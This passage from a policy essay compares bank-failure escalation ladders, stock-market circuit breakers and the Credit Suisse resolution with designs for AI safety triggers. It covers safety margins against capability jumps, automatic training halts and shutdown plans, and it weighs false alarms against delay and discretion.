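The next table applies the rule to two sudden jumps on the index of general ability. The best models used to gain 15 points a year on this index, and Anthropic's have recently gained about 29. The smaller jump, 2.3 points, is the largest surprise among the early reasoning models. The larger jump, 7.5 points, is half a year of progress at the old pace.

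| Pace and response time | Progress during the response | Largest jump | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, nine months | 11.3 | 2.3 | 13.6 |
| 15 points a year, nine months | 11.3 | 7.5 | 18.8 |
| 29 points a year, nine months | 21.8 | 7.5 | 29.3 |
| 29 points a year, one month | 2.4 | 7.5 | 9.9 |

A developer that builds its safeguards in advance and tests every few weeks might move from the third row of the table to the last, which would cut the margin by two thirds. Most of the remaining margin is the allowance for a jump, which a faster response cannot reduce.

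PCA's closing threshold leaves a margin of two percentage points. A typical failing bank loses about 0.15 points a month, so the 90 days allowed for closing it use up roughly 0.45 points and leave room for a sudden drop of about 1.5 points. Republic First's ratio fell by 8.4 points in one day. To absorb that, the threshold would have had to be almost 9%. Regulators would then have closed Republic First by the end of 2019, when its ratio was 7.54%, along with every sound bank below the threshold. Counting the bond losses earlier would have been far less disruptive than raising the threshold.

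#### When no margin is wide enough

The rule depends on the size of the largest plausible jump, which nobody knows for AI. Suppose one new model in ten beats the trend by more than 5 points. The margin then depends on how quickly larger jumps become rarer. In the middle column below, the chance of a larger jump halves with every two extra points. In the last column, it halves each time the size of the jump doubles.

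| Accepted chance that a new model's jump exceeds the allowance | Allowance if large jumps are rare | Allowance if large jumps are common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 1% | 12 points | 50 points |
| 0.1% | 18 points | 500 points |

The best score on the index rose by 52 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If danger began at Fable's level, a 50-point margin would put the alarm just above GPT-4, and nearly every leading model since then would have set it off. A 500-point margin is meaningless on this scale.

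Past releases may not show which column is closer to the truth. Even if large jumps are common in this sense, there is a 28% chance that 30 releases in a row include no jump above 12 points.

If very large jumps are likely enough, the alarm has to go off even for models in everyday use. In that case, the developer might as well apply the safeguards to every new model and relax them when evidence shows they are unnecessary. The response time after a jump is then zero, because the safeguards are already in place. Anthropic took a similar approach when it activated ASL-3.

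This works only up to the strength of the safeguards that already exist. A developer cannot apply by default security against government hackers that would take years to build. Relaxing the safeguards also requires someone to judge the evidence, and that judgment can be wrong, as the FDIC's probably was when it loosened its formal controls on Republic First.

### Automatic halts: the stock market's circuit breakers

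An automatic halt takes effect without waiting for anyone to decide. In 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all stock trading after a large fall. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the rest of the day. From 3:25 p.m. only the 20% halt applies.

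Exchanges had trouble finding the right thresholds for halting trading, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first halt came in October 1997, when the Dow was down only 4.5%. A second halt within the hour ended trading for the day. The consensus afterward was that the thresholds were too low and that having them so close together may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow fell by about 9% and rebounded within minutes without reaching the first threshold, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds.

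The present thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The index fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and on March 16 the drop came one second after trading opened. Each time, the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities. Staff at the futures exchange CME had to stop trading by hand, which took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

The MWCB Working Group found that prices swung less after trading resumed, and that every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. But its members came from the exchanges and their regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were judging rules they had helped to write. Prices might also have settled without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the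 Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, but that the halts increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

#### Do traders hurry to sell before a halt?

If investors expect a trading halt, they may sell early to avoid getting stuck, and their selling can bring the halt on. Traders call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. As a halt approaches in the model, shares become riskier to own because their owners may be unable to sell them, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The researchers also examined trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market neared the threshold for a halt, trading increased and prices swung more, and the swings grew faster close to the threshold.

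China's experience seems to fit. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. The breaker stopped trading on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

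*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 brief trading interruptions on two large European exchanges and found the opposite, that trading slowed as an interruption approached. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt in March 2020, which suggested that 7% had no special pull, but this is a weak argument because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought price falls that month appeared to speed up near the threshold, though it is hard to know what would have happened without a threshold.

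The length of the halt may explain part of the disagreement, since traders have little reason to rush to trade before a brief halt but good reason to if the market might close for the day. The Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20% threshold.

At a bank, an automatic halt would mean freezing withdrawals. This could leave a company unable to pay its staff, which is far more harmful than being unable to sell shares for 15 minutes. Depositors who expected a freeze would therefore have an even stronger reason to withdraw their money early, so the prospect of a halt could itself start a run.

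An AI training run is better suited to a halt than a bank is, because it has no depositors who can leave. The developer may still rush to finish before a known milestone. A two-week pause lengthens a 90-day run by about 16%, which is expensive but does not damage the model. Measurement is the harder requirement, because an automatic halt cannot begin until a test triggers it. Some AI developers run their full tests only every few months, while the S&P 500 updates every second.

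### A final step prepared in advance: Credit Suisse

Authorities can prepare the last measure long before they need it, instead of relying on the earlier rungs. The Swiss authorities did this for Credit Suisse and then chose a different measure.

FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial supervisor, reports that years of scandals and management errors had cost Credit Suisse its customers' trust. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and recorded 382 problems, classing 113 of them as high or critical risks. Yet the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements to the end, so a ladder like prompt corrective action (PCA) would not have triggered intervention.

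In summer 2022 FINMA told Credit Suisse to prepare for an emergency by getting parts of its business, and later the whole bank, ready for sale. In October customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, which the bank paid from its own reserves. Meanwhile, FINMA and foreign regulators worked out a restructuring. It would at first have taken seven to ten days to carry out, but they cut that to five, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

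A second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday, March 15, 2023, and by Sunday the bank was no longer viable. Under the plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, written off CHF 16 billion of one type of bond and turned CHF 57 billion of another into shares, a conversion regulators call a bail-in. Large international banks issue such bonds in ordinary times so that investors rather than taxpayers supply new capital in a crisis. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, compared with the 6.5% an American bank needs to count as well capitalized.

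The authorities instead arranged a merger with UBS, the other large Swiss bank. The government issued an emergency decree that let the merger go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. It also guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS bore the first CHF 5 billion. The Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, offered up to CHF 250 billion in credit. UBS gave up the guarantee in August, and the government earned CHF 200 million in fees.

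#### Why the authorities did not use the plan

The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023) examines the risks of the bail-in:

- American investors held some of the bonds, and registering new shares under US law takes longer than a weekend. An exemption probably applied, but the US regulator generally does not confirm exemptions in advance.
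- The central bank and the finance ministry feared that imposing losses on bondholders in a nervous market could set off a global financial crisis. Most of the people the group interviewed thought this risk much smaller.
- FINMA doubted that customers would quickly regain confidence in the bank, however much capital it had.

FINMA's doubt suggests that the plan did not fit the problem. A bail-in supplies capital, and Credit Suisse already had enough capital to meet its requirements. It lacked trust, which a merger with a stronger bank could provide overnight. The Expert Group on Banking Stability also thinks the plan may have been too rigid. FINMA had prepared to restructure the bank in its existing form, but not to move it into a temporary bank or sell parts of it during the process, options that might have allowed more time.

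The Financial Stability Board concludes that the plan was ready and that the international rules behind it are sound. But the Board was reviewing its own rules, and nobody can know whether customers would have stayed on Monday. Wenger (2025), in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*, reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found the merger had helped prevent a global financial crisis.

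The preparation was still useful. FINMA would have carried out the plan if the merger talks had failed on Sunday, so the authorities did not have to accept whatever terms UBS offered. They would not have the same choice if UBS failed, because no other large Swiss bank could take it over. The final step of a ladder is more reliable if the authorities have several ways to carry it out.

Mehta proposes that AI developers write plans, modeled on the "living wills" of large banks, for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. Writing such a plan could reveal which other systems depend on the model, before anyone has to switch it off. The developer would also have to rehearse the plan. FINMA had approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan, but some of its measures could not be carried out as planned when the crisis came.

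### What can be undone afterward

Money can repair much of the harm from a late response at a bank. A central bank can lend to stop a run, and deposit insurance can pay customers if the bank fails anyway. All 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023 borrowed, and 20 survived the month. Money can't repair everything, since Credit Suisse no longer exists as an independent bank and somebody has to bear the losses, but most customers can go on with their lives.

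AI has no comparable remedy. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can improve security for its next model, but it cannot regain control of the stolen one, because the thief can make any number of further copies. A better filter cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out on a hospital with the model's help.

This difference affects how wide a safety margin should be. Let *p* be the chance that the response comes too late, *H* the harm if it does, and *r* the share of the harm that someone can repair. The expected lasting harm is

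*p* × *H* × (1 − *r*).

If lending and insurance repair 90% of the harm, an overseer can accept ten times the chance of a late response and still expect the same lasting harm. In the earlier example, accepting a 10% chance instead of 1% reduces the allowance for jumps from 12 points to 5 if large jumps are rare, and from 50 to 5 if they are common. Almost none of the harm from stolen weights can be repaired (*r* is close to zero), so the developer needs the larger allowance.

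An AI developer can often prevent harm in a way that a bank cannot. It can stop training, keep a finished model from the public, or cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. Its strongest tools apply before anyone uses or steals the model. A bank in a run can do nothing comparable, because its customers decide whether to withdraw, and the strongest tools in banking apply after the failure begins.

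This advantage suggests putting the strictest checks just before irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights or connecting a model to outside systems. But a thief can still take a model that the developer withholds. The developer could delete the weights, but it would lose all the money it spent on training. Some harm may also happen inside the company before release, as in the cybersecurity tests. And a developer that can stop may decide not to if its competitors continue, although OpenAI did pause in 2026.

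### What the surviving designs cost

Every design that works after a jump costs something in false alarms, delay or discretion.

| Design | False alarms | Delay | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier triggers | Many; most banks with large bond losses never had a run | Harmless firms spend time on plans and restrictions | Someone has to judge signs such as poor management |
| Wider safety margin | More with every point of margin | Safeguards hold back models that do not need them | Someone has to estimate the largest jump |
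| Power to skip rungs | Few, if officials judge well | Officials may wait for more evidence | The most of any design |
| Automatic halt | Every harmless crossing | 15 minutes in the stock market, perhaps weeks in AI training | Little, once someone has set the threshold |
| Strict safeguards by default | Every harmless model bears the burden | Lasts until the evidence is good enough | Someone has to decide what counts as good enough |
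| Speed limit | Slows safe progress too | Postpones the benefits of new models | Officials have to set and revise the limit |
| Prepared final step | Few, because officials use it only at the end | Months of preparation, none of it during the crisis | Officials can choose something else at the last moment |

The drawbacks of discretion are the hardest to estimate. The Swiss authorities used their discretion to choose a merger that calmed the markets, while Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were able to delay. Giving officials more power does not guarantee speed, because the firm can go to court. According to the Expert Group, some FINMA rulings have taken several years to become final.

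A developer or regulator can limit discretion when speed matters most and allow it afterward. For example, an AI training run could stop automatically at an alarm, and people could then take two weeks to decide whether to resume it. Stopping the run in a real emergency would no longer depend on anyone's willingness to act, though a false alarm would delay the run by two weeks.

The rule for restarting would matter as much as the alarm. Stock trading resumes after 15 minutes because investors need a market and a short pause is enough to gather information. An AI run that restarted on a timer could continue before anyone understood the result. Without a timer, the company would lose money every day of the pause and press for an early answer, so someone who does not bear that loss should probably decide when to restart.
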